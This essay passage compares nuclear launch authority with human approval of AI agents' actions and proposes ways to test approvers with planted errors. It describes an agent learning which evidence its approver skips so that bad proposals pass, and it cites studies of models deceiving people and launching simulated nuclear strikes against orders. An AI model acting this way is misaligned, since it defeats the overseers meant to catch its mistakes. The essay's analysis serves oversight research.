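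Proposals to reform launch authority mostly concern a president who wants to strike first. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* warns that the procedure emphasizes speed so much that a president could "railroad" commanders into an attack without apparent cause. Wellerstein describes a 1972 bill by Representative Ron Dellums that would have required Congress to approve any first use, except in response to nuclear use by others. The bill would not have prevented a launch on a false warning, because the president would believe that this first use was a response.

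Another proposal, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, would require the president to get consent from the next two people in the line of succession if they could be reached in time. This would cover false warnings too, and one of the two might be more willing to refuse than the president. But they would presumably hear the same briefing as the president, so they would add their judgment but no new evidence. Similarly, a company that asks two people to approve an AI agent's commands gains little if both read the same one-line prompt. Wellerstein also notes that small groups may be prone to groupthink, while members of large groups may stop feeling responsible.

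### What a clean record can prove

No known false alarm has led a president to order a launch. Wellerstein often hears a version of this, "so far this hasn't been a major problem", as a reason not to study who should hold launch authority. He rejects it partly because the command system has changed so much over the decades that its past is a poor guide.

He also doesn't mention that the clean record is no evidence either way of how well presidents recognise false warnings. Officers dismissed the best-documented false alarms, apparently before anyone with launch authority had to decide. If a president never hears about an alarm, the president's judgement can't affect the outcome. Anyone who defends the first premise should also admit that no president is known to have failed.

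The record provides a little evidence about how reliably officers caught false alarms. Public accounts from 1979 to 1983 include five that they caught. If officers missed as many as 45% of false alarms, they would have had about a 5% chance of catching all five. If secret files contained another 20, all caught, we could rule out failure rates above about 11% by the same reasoning. Even an 11% failure rate would be worrying in a nuclear warning system. The secret cases may include alarms that came much closer to a launch as well as routine ones that officers dismissed at once, so it is hard to guess how they would change the estimate.

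The first premise therefore rests mainly on how a launch call works. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, supports it in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. He expects that any president will probably lack "a deep understanding" of the system behind the decision. After watching many exercises, he also thinks the president is highly likely to be uncertain in the minutes that matter. This is expert opinion rather than data, and an uncertain president might well do nothing, which is the right response to a false alarm.

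### The option to wait

A president doesn't have to decide before incoming missiles arrive. Dumbacher notes that current policy lets him "ride out" an attack, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while under attack. Submarines would probably survive to retaliate, and some land-based missiles might too. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* reports simulations by Montoya and Kemp in which at least 100 and possibly 200 of the land-based missiles survive a Russian first strike. The article still defends keeping the option to launch them promptly.

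Waiting protects against false warnings even if the president can't recognise them. A president who always waits responds the same way at first to true and false warnings, so at that point he scores zero on the measure of oversight. Within half an hour, he will know whether the warning was true by whether there are explosions.

The option to wait should also make a president more cautious about launching at once. In the earlier example, a launch on a false warning was 20 times as bad as a failure to launch after a true one, so the threshold for launching was about a 95% chance of attack. If surviving submarines make failing to launch at once only a tenth as bad, the ratio becomes 200 to 1 and the threshold rises to 99.5%. Even after two independent alarms, the chance of an attack in that example was 91%, well below the new threshold.

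But permission to wait may not be enough. Winnefeld worries that a president might think his only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing. If he does nothing and the attack is real, he may die before he can order a response, and getting a valid order from a successor would be very difficult. Winnefeld proposes another option, "decide under attack", in which the president would order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later unless he recalled it.

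| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Immediate retaliation | A nuclear war started by mistake |
| Give no order | Possibly no retaliation, if the command system is lost | A close call |
| Order a delayed response | Retaliation hours later, even if the president dies | He recalls the order |

The delayed order would still lead to disaster if the warning were false and, during those few hours, either the whole command system failed or the president became incapacitated with no successor at hand. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely. Dumbacher doubts the military will adopt his idea, because she sees problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

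The option to wait is a good objection to the claim that launch authority must always be a weak check. It strengthens the check by removing the deadline, without changing anything else about nuclear weapons. This gives some support to the third premise, that the check is weak because of the conditions of the decision rather than the weapons themselves.

### Whether AI will influence launch decisions

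Some analysts think worries about AI in launch decisions are largely misplaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgment. It adds that militaries want AI for quick, repeated strikes on moving targets, while nuclear weapons are meant for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence about what China buys openly, but a secret project to put AI into nuclear command would be unlikely to appear in a published request.

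Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more divided. Militaries want weapons that work and that they can control, so they have reasons not to automate warning completely, and faster detection might give leaders more time. But he thinks people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their forces would survive to retaliate.

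A leader might also automate a launch on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO countries helped defend Estonia. In all three experiments, they found some evidence that people took the threat more seriously, or were more willing to give in to it, if a computer would carry it out. They call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and don't recommend such systems. Still, a leader who wants others to believe a threat has a motive to give up control, a step that AI Frontiers treats as almost unthinkable.

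The Soviet Union built something close to this, a semi-automatic system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. It looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. A human would still have made the final decision, but might have known little beyond what the system reported.

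AI can influence a launch decision even if a human still makes it. A president who knows only what the warning system reports could follow it and still feel entirely in charge. Dumbacher finds that most of the current modernisation of American nuclear systems replaces analogue equipment with digital and does not necessarily add machine learning. She expects exceptions in planning, intelligence data and early warning, and considers inaccurate information the main risk from AI. A study from the Institute for Defense Analyses recommends better tools for presenting information to a president during a nuclear crisis. Such tools would affect what the president understands, even though he would still make the decision.

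Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang warn of this danger in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), saying that leaders could be "more trapped by AI advice than empowered". They want states to keep warning systems separate from the systems that authorise a launch, with a person carrying information between them. AI Frontiers also expects AI to add to misperception in a crisis and shorten the time for decisions. The two sides therefore disagree more about which danger deserves attention than about how AI could affect a leader's information.

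The argument about AI agents doesn't depend on who is right about AI in warning systems. Ordinary computers caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Even if no government ever uses AI in a warning system, an approver without independent evidence will still be badly placed to notice a machine's mistake.

### Small, reversible actions

Most of what an AI agent does is nothing like ordering a launch. It opens a file, changes a line, runs a test and changes the line back. This is probably the best objection to the second premise, though it doesn't appear in the work discussed here, perhaps because that work is about weapons. A programmer who approves a bad edit can usually restore the earlier version in a minute, and learns something about the agent by doing so. The programmer can also often check independent evidence quickly, and doesn't have to decide before a missile arrives.

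Horowitz's account of how trust develops strengthens the objection. He thinks trust comes to match a technology's real abilities as people gain knowledge and experience of it. The user of a coding agent might get that experience within weeks. Officers who watch for missiles may spend a whole career without seeing a real attack, so they can learn how often the system raises false alarms but not how it performs during an attack.

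The objection is right about most actions, but the harm may come from the exceptions, and experience with ordinary mistakes doesn't prepare people for those. Someone whose agent leaks a password may not find out for months, and may never connect the leak to the command they approved.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. Suppose an agent copies some customer records into a temporary folder, shares the folder with a colleague's account, and then turns on a public link so that a test can reach the folder. No single approval prompt shows the user the whole plan. The user could undo any one of these steps, but nobody can undo the result once a stranger has downloaded the records.

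The number of actions matters too. A president would face a launch decision once at most, while approvers at a large company might have a serious, irreversible mistake to catch about every hour. Suppose the company runs 10,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is such a mistake. That makes 20 mistakes a day. If approvers catch 5% of them, about the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, 19 get through. Apart from the 5% catch rate, the figures in this example are invented.

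The second premise is therefore false for ordinary agent actions. It is plausible for the few that do lasting harm, that the approver can't test beforehand, and that arrive among many harmless ones or with little time to decide. The argument's conclusion should cover only sign-offs on those few actions.

### A source with aims of its own

The AI case may be worse than the nuclear one in another respect. The Modern War Institute essay observes that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping an AI system's values and actions compatible with what people want. It argues that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The essay is mainly about superintelligence, AI that is better than humans in every intellectual field. But a much weaker agent could cause the same problem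 for the person approving its proposals if it had learned to get them accepted.

A system's aims affect how easily people can detect its errors. In June 1980, officers spotted the errors caused by a faulty chip partly because different command posts received different numbers. A system trying to be believed would avoid that inconsistency.

Checking can also be less effective against motivated errors than against random faults. Suppose an approver always checks the same nine of ten kinds of evidence. If mistakes are equally likely to show up in any of the ten, she will catch 90% of them. But if an agent has learned from her past answers which kind she skips, the faults in its bad proposals may all be there, and she could catch none, even with the same evidence and diligence.

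It is unclear how often current agents do anything like this. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human judgments could make a model's wrong answers more convincing, without anyone intending it. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which language models in simulated settings deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The study is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish how often this happens, because models may behave differently in a simulated war than in ordinary work and the ones tested are no longer the newest.

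The contrast with nuclear warning is also incomplete, because an enemy has aims even though sensors don't. Winnefeld mentions a false warning produced by a cyberattack, and Klare and Liang discuss hostile tampering with the data used to train warning software. In those cases the deceiver is outside the system and has to break in, whereas an AI agent with its own aims already chooses the evidence and writes the explanation.

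Other kinds of nuclear security can rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Russian missiles that looked the same from the outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument shows whether an AI model will cause harm. Researchers have methods for studying what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these are not yet good enough to produce evidence all experts would accept.

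### Where the deadline comes from

The third premise is that lack of evidence, time and readiness to refuse would weaken any approval. One might object that the nuclear conditions have special causes. A president has to hurry because missiles fly fast and the country wants its enemies to be sure it can retaliate. Wellerstein reports the worry that if several people had to agree to a launch, an enemy might think it could block retaliation by eliminating one of them. By contrast, a competitor would gain little by making a programmer's second reviewer unreachable. The pressure on people who approve an AI agent's actions comes mostly from commerce and convenience, and the people in charge could reduce it whenever they chose.

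This is true, and it makes the AI case more hopeful. It doesn't refute the premise, because a shortage of time may have the same effect whatever its cause. A reviewer with six seconds to read a command will miss a subtle mistake whether the hurry comes from an enemy attack or a sales target. The experiments on automated aids and planted commands also found that people checked poorly, even though no nuclear weapons were involved. Better conditions seem to help, as they did for the officers with direct sensor data in 1979 and for the participants in Yan's study, though neither case shows which condition mattered most.

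Commercial pressure may also be harder to relax than it looks, because a company that gives its reviewers twice as long will release products later than a rival that doesn't. Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences between nuclear weapons and AI from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. One is that governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies compete to develop AI and may undervalue national interests. The others are that AI is digital and changes much faster. Rapid change is a particular problem for approvers, since what they have learned about an agent's behavior may be out of date after the next release.

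Some AI agents will also face adversaries, which makes the deadline for human approval as inherent as it is in a missile attack. A program that defends a computer network, for example, can't wait an hour for approval while an attacker copies files. The Modern War Institute essay quotes a 1960 warning that "the slowness of our actions" might nullify human control of machines.

The stigma against using nuclear weapons may make launch authority a better safeguard than the first premise suggests. Dumbacher describes a "nuclear taboo" so strong that leaders don't feel free to use the weapons. It seems reasonable to infer, though she doesn't, that a president who felt this taboo would need overwhelming evidence before launching and would therefore reject many false warnings. He might also reject true ones, so his score on the measure might not improve, but a war by mistake would be less likely.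 Users of coding agents, by contrast, approve nearly everything, so if the taboo affects the comparison, it makes the AI case look worse.

### The differences side by side

In the table, "better" means a sign-off on an AI agent is likely to be a stronger check than launch authority in that respect, or its failure would do less harm. A dash in the last column marks an inference that none of the authors discussed here draws.

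| Difference | Nuclear launch | AI agent | AI case | Drawn by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after launch | Usually possible | Better | – |
| Learning from errors | No real attack to learn from | Frequent, for errors that show | Better | Based on Horowitz |
| Source of the deadline | Flight times and deterrence | Mostly the organisation's choice | Better, except against attackers | Based on Amoroso and colleagues |
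| Testing the approver | Only in exercises | Possible in ordinary sessions | Better | – |
| Separate evidence | Satellites and radars already in place | Often available, but the user has to look | Better if the user looks, otherwise worse | – |
| Number of decisions | One at most, for nearly any president | Up to hundreds a day for each user | Worse | – |
| Aims of the source | None, though an enemy may interfere | Possibly its own | Worse | Modern War Institute |
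| Physical verification | Possible for weapons | Nothing comparable for a model's behaviour | Worse | Fujimoto and Benz |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Worse | Kissinger and Allison |
| First inclination | To refuse | To approve | Worse | – |

The fourth row may be the most useful in practice. Anthropic could test approvers with planted commands, but no one can test presidents this way. Presidents know when they are in an exercise, and a convincing false warning outside one would be too dangerous to send.

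Most of the advantages of AI sign-off appear only if somebody uses them, by keeping a backup, opening the folder or allowing more time. The disadvantages arise without any such effort, because an agent routinely produces hundreds of requests and writes its own explanations. Counting the rows therefore would not settle whether AI sign-off is better off overall. The nuclear comparison is most accurate for organisations that give agents access to live systems and rely on the prompt alone, and least accurate for a programmer working on a copy with an hour to spare.

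## Making a sign-off count and testing whether it does

Sign-off on AI agents has advantages over launch authority, but the failures in both fields suggest that organisations can use those advantages only under five conditions. Evidence of a mistake has to come from an independent channel, and the approver has to be able to evaluate the output. The approver also needs enough time to look and few enough requests to keep paying attention. Refusing has to be safe and carry no penalty.

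| Condition | For a nuclear launch | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channel | Satellites and radars that report separately | Outside evaluators who choose their own tests |
| Output the approver can evaluate | Strike options that planners reviewed beforehand | Plans instead of single commands |
| Enough time | Forces and policies that allow a later decision | A delay before an action becomes final |
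| Safe refusal without penalty | Consent from a second person who is free to refuse | Steps that the user can undo |
| Few enough requests | Duty officers who screen alarms | Software that handles routine requests |

### What the measures cost

Two types of sensor cost more than one, and officers have to wait for the slower of them. But a second type is valuable even if it isn't fully separate from the first. In the earlier example, a second alarm raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 47% even though the sensors shared one fault in a hundred. Nobody can be sure that two sensors are separate, since a part they share may fail only once in decades, and that is a reason to keep looking for shared parts.

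Outside evaluators can give executives who approve the release of an AI model a second source of evidence. They need time and access that a developer may be reluctant to give. If the developer pays them and proposes the tests, they add people but little new evidence. The evaluators should choose what to test themselves, because the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example got extra convictions by choosing what to investigate.

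Reviewing strike options in advance gives planners and lawyers time to evaluate them, but the options may not suit the actual crisis. Software that could write a new option in minutes would then be very tempting, although nobody on the call could evaluate the result. Users can judge an AI agent's plan more easily than a series of commands, but they have to settle more before the work begins. The main objection to approving plans is that the agent may do something the plan didn't mention. Approval is a much better check if software also compares each later command with the plan.

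Checking every item may not be the best use of an expert's time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. These reports describe how the work felt, so they don't show which approach catches more errors.

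A president would have more time to decide if the country could safely respond later. In an analysis for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn recommend changes to nuclear forces and policy that would reduce vulnerability to short-warning attacks and give American and Russian leaders more than minutes to decide. But forces that can survive an attack are expensive, and part of the plan depends on Russia, which could move its submarines closer at any time. An organisation that uses AI agents can usually create the time itself. It could hold every deletion for a day so that anyone who notices a mistake can cancel it. Work that depends on the deletion would have to wait, and the delay doesn't help if an agent has already posted a password in public.

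Some refusals cause damage themselves. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and asks for approval halfway through. A refusal would leave half the records in each database, so the user will probably approve whatever the agent proposes. If the agent had copied the records and left the originals alone, the user could refuse at any point. Working this way takes more storage and planning, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Managers also have to make sure that people aren't penalized for refusing. People might then refuse too often, so a fair test also has to count refusals of good proposals.

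Attention fades quickly in repetitive checking. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It dropped by 2% at first, then fell faster as the shift went on.

Duty officers already protect presidents from this problem by dismissing false alarms before they reach the president, although presidents then get almost no practice. Software can similarly screen AI agents' requests before users see them. Suppose agents make 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a classifier automatically approves 9,700 harmless ones. The user then sees only 300 requests, of which one in 30 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. With both kinds of screening, however, the approver never sees what the screener wrongly dismisses or allows.

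### A second person's consent

Several proposals would give other people a role in a launch decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), former Clinton administration officials Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake suggest that, when possible, the president consult a small group of senior cabinet members and legislators before any nuclear strike. They also want Congress to require the president to consult its leaders before a first use of nuclear weapons, perhaps with exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack. They doubt that an officer's refusal would stop a president willing to fire anyone in the way.

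People whom the president must consult can object but can't block the decision, so consultation works only if the president listens. Requiring consent is a stronger check. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill introduced by Representative Scott Peters, would forbid spending on a first strike unless the secretary of defense had written to congressional leaders no more than seven days beforehand. According to congress.wiki's summary of the bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), the secretary would have to certify that the president's decision was valid and legal.

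A secretary could refuse to certify, but the president could then dismiss them. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would require consent from the next two people in the line of succession, the vice president and the Speaker of the House, whom the president can't fire. According to the congress.wiki summary, the bill also exempts cases where American systems detect an incoming missile. If so, it would not apply when those systems detect a missile that isn't there, the case in which a machine's error could do the most harm.

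Another bill, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, might do more about false warnings, although its supporters mostly talk about impulsive presidents. Its main provisions, quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, would require a declaration of war that expressly authorised any first use. They would count a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. If those words mean that a weapon has exploded, the president could not launch on a warning alone. If the officials may confirm a strike while the missiles are still in flight, they would probably rely on the same data as everyone else on the call. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and Congress had held no hearings on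 it when Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* appeared.

Opponents of such reforms worry that involving more people would slow a launch and weaken deterrence. The objection is serious when missiles may be on their way, but weak when the president wants to strike first and nobody is attacking.

### Planting known errors

An organisation could adopt all these measures and still not know whether its approvers catch mistakes. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls for principles that emphasise safety and reliability testing when states put AI into nuclear systems. The people who approve a system's output need testing too.

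Most organisations can easily find out how often people approve or override a system, but neither figure measures oversight. The overall refusal rate combines three things that the organisation doesn't know:

refusal rate = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share right × refusal rate for right proposals)

An approver who refuses 3% of requests could be catching every error if 3% of the requests are wrong, but catches at most three errors in ten if 10% are wrong. To measure the share of errors an approver catches, a tester can plant requests known to be wrong and count how many the approver refuses.

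Many airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports something suspicious, the software reveals whether it had planted an image there. European rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few planted images. The images also help screeners stay alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and real bombs are extremely rare.

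*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers 1,199,838 of these tests, which 728 screeners took at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software planted images in 2.9% of bags. The paper also covers 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their baggage.

Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, which was lower than their detection rate for planted images. But screeners whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The detection rate for planted images is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but it overestimates how many real weapons they would find.

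Comparing people fairly takes many tests. With about 100 per screener, the reliability of the scores was 0.7, so 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests per screener on average.

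The airport data lack a usable false-alarm rate, partly because screeners also stop bags for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A test of people who approve AI agents' actions should include proposals known to be right as well as wrong ones, so that random refusals aren't mistaken for skill.

### How many errors to plant

An approver who misses 5% of planted errors has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching n in a row, which is 5.1% for 58 errors and 4.9% for 59. If an approver catches 59 out of 59, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the approver's miss rate is below 5%. If the approver misses one, the tester needs 93 planted errors in total to make the same claim.

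| Claim at 95% confidence | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of errors and how many misses to allow beforehand. Otherwise the tester might keep adding tests until a poor approver happened to pass. The test also fails many good approvers. Someone who misses 2% of errors has only a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a single miss is a reason for more testing rather than a reprimand.

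These numbers apply to one approver and one kind of error. Catching 59 dangerous deletions is no evidence that the approver would notice a leaked password. Anthropic's experiment planted only one command per tester, so it gave a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any individual. If errors were planted at the airport's rate of 2.9%, an approver would have to answer about 2,000 requests to see 59 of them, which would take 20 working days at 100 requests a day.

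### How planted tests mislead

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on planted images from an airport. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. The odd angles made weapons easier to spot, but without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

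The choice of bag mattered more. When the researchers left out images of uncluttered baggage, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. Terrorists would presumably hide a bomb in a cluttered bag, so the full set of images made screeners look better than they were.

A company that tests its approvers could easily make the same mistake. Approvers who reject a command to erase an entire disk may still miss the deletion of one folder that a colleague needs. Real mistakes by agents, shown with the agents' own explanations, would probably make better tests. Even these leave out mistakes that nobody has recognised yet, which is a serious gap when people can't evaluate the output.

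Approvers may also come to recognise the tests. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its test images each year, so screeners could see many of the same images again. Their detection rate rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity.

Screeners may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe when they report a suspicious item and the software indicates that it wasn't a planted one. This is one reason Buser and colleagues don't want planted images to replace covert tests.

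Someone also has to make sure the tests happen. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff at about half of American airports with body scanners reported no results from bomb drills on those machines between March 2011 and February 2013. The drills were required, but the agency in charge said it was unclear which office should enforce the rule.

### Testing a president

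To show that a president misses fewer than 5% of false warnings, a tester would have to send 59 of them, or one every 25 days of a four-year term, and then start again with the next president. The warnings would have to be convincing, but a president who believed one might order a real launch, and another country might see American forces preparing for it.

The military can test duty officers more safely on equipment with no connection to the live system, since test data played a part in the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. It has many duty officers, and they could face far more simulated warnings than a president has time for.

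For presidents, exercises are more useful as training than as measurement. In Tao's experiment, one obvious mistake by the AI removed its influence on people's decision to strike. An exercise in which the warning turns out to be false might similarly make a president more careful, but it could also make them doubt a true warning.

### A limit on the chance of an accidental launch

Nobody can measure a president's judgment well, so another approach is to make safety depend less on it. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that states agree on a maximum probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each state could choose its own mix of people, AI and older technology to stay below that limit.

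They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to rely mainly on rules about which safety features a reactor must have. By 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also set a benchmark for results, under which a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a regulator who requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but lets the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

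Engineers can estimate the probability of an accidental launch with an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Suppose warning software falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Other systems fail to correct the error 1 time in 1,000, officers then fail to notice it 1 time in 100, and the president then orders a launch 1 time in 10. The probability is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000,000 per year. But if whatever causes the other systems to miss the error also misleads the officers half the time, the probability is 50 times higher.

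The calculation would force governments to examine weaknesses that a pledge to keep a human in the loop can hide, but its result is only as good as the estimates behind it. Experience could never confirm a figure this low, since that would take about 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan admit that the method has trouble with human and organisational factors, and that the risk may be impossible to quantify confidently or too high even at its lowest achievable level. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would reveal how little the pledges guarantee.

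The president would still be the last branch of the tree. A cautious analyst would assume that the president always launches if a false warning gets that far, and would therefore require the other safeguards to be ten times better. Any false warning the president did reject would then add to the safety margin. The president would also still decide whether and how to answer a real attack, which is a question of values that no limit on accidents can settle.

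Companies could do a similar calculation for AI agents with much better data. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught little beyond what the classifier caught, so a cautious designer would give the human approver very little credit here too.

### Building human intent in earlier

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University would move the main human decision earlier, by building a commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that guide every automated decision. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that approving a strike at the last moment is too late, because software may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets. But approving every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

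One proposal describes an AI agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), sorted by how quickly its parts change. The low frequencies represent lasting parts, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part. Applying it to A(f) gives S(f), which is what the system does. Near a village, for example, the weights might hold back quick reactions while keeping the mission's lasting limits at full effect.

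This picture is helpful, but engineers could not yet build a system from it, because Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or how to turn an order into weights. Weights are also a poor way to express a prohibition. A commander who forbids attacks on hospitals wants none at all, not just fewer, so the fixed constraints would have to rule them out.

A bigger problem is that people can't foresee everything. In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than those who judged each action as it came. The president's intent already enters nuclear planning years before a crisis, through guidance that shapes the strike options. That guidance can rule out a target the president would never want to hit, but it can't show whether a particular warning is true.

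People can at least test early decisions thoroughly. A team could run a set of rules on thousands of recorded cases, including known errors, before the system takes any real action. That is far more than the 299 needed to show a miss rate below 1%, and nobody has to stay alert through all of them.

The Breaking Defense proposal shifts authority from real-time decisions towards "the design and calibration of decision environments", which leaves the final approver little to do. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published a month earlier, gives people a larger part. It requires human approval at set thresholds of escalation, outputs that people can understand, and records that they can audit. The use of nuclear weapons would presumably be one such threshold. For an AI agent, the threshold might be the first step that nobody can undo. The person approving that step would still be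 judging a proposal that software had prepared, and would need independent evidence and enough time to judge it well.
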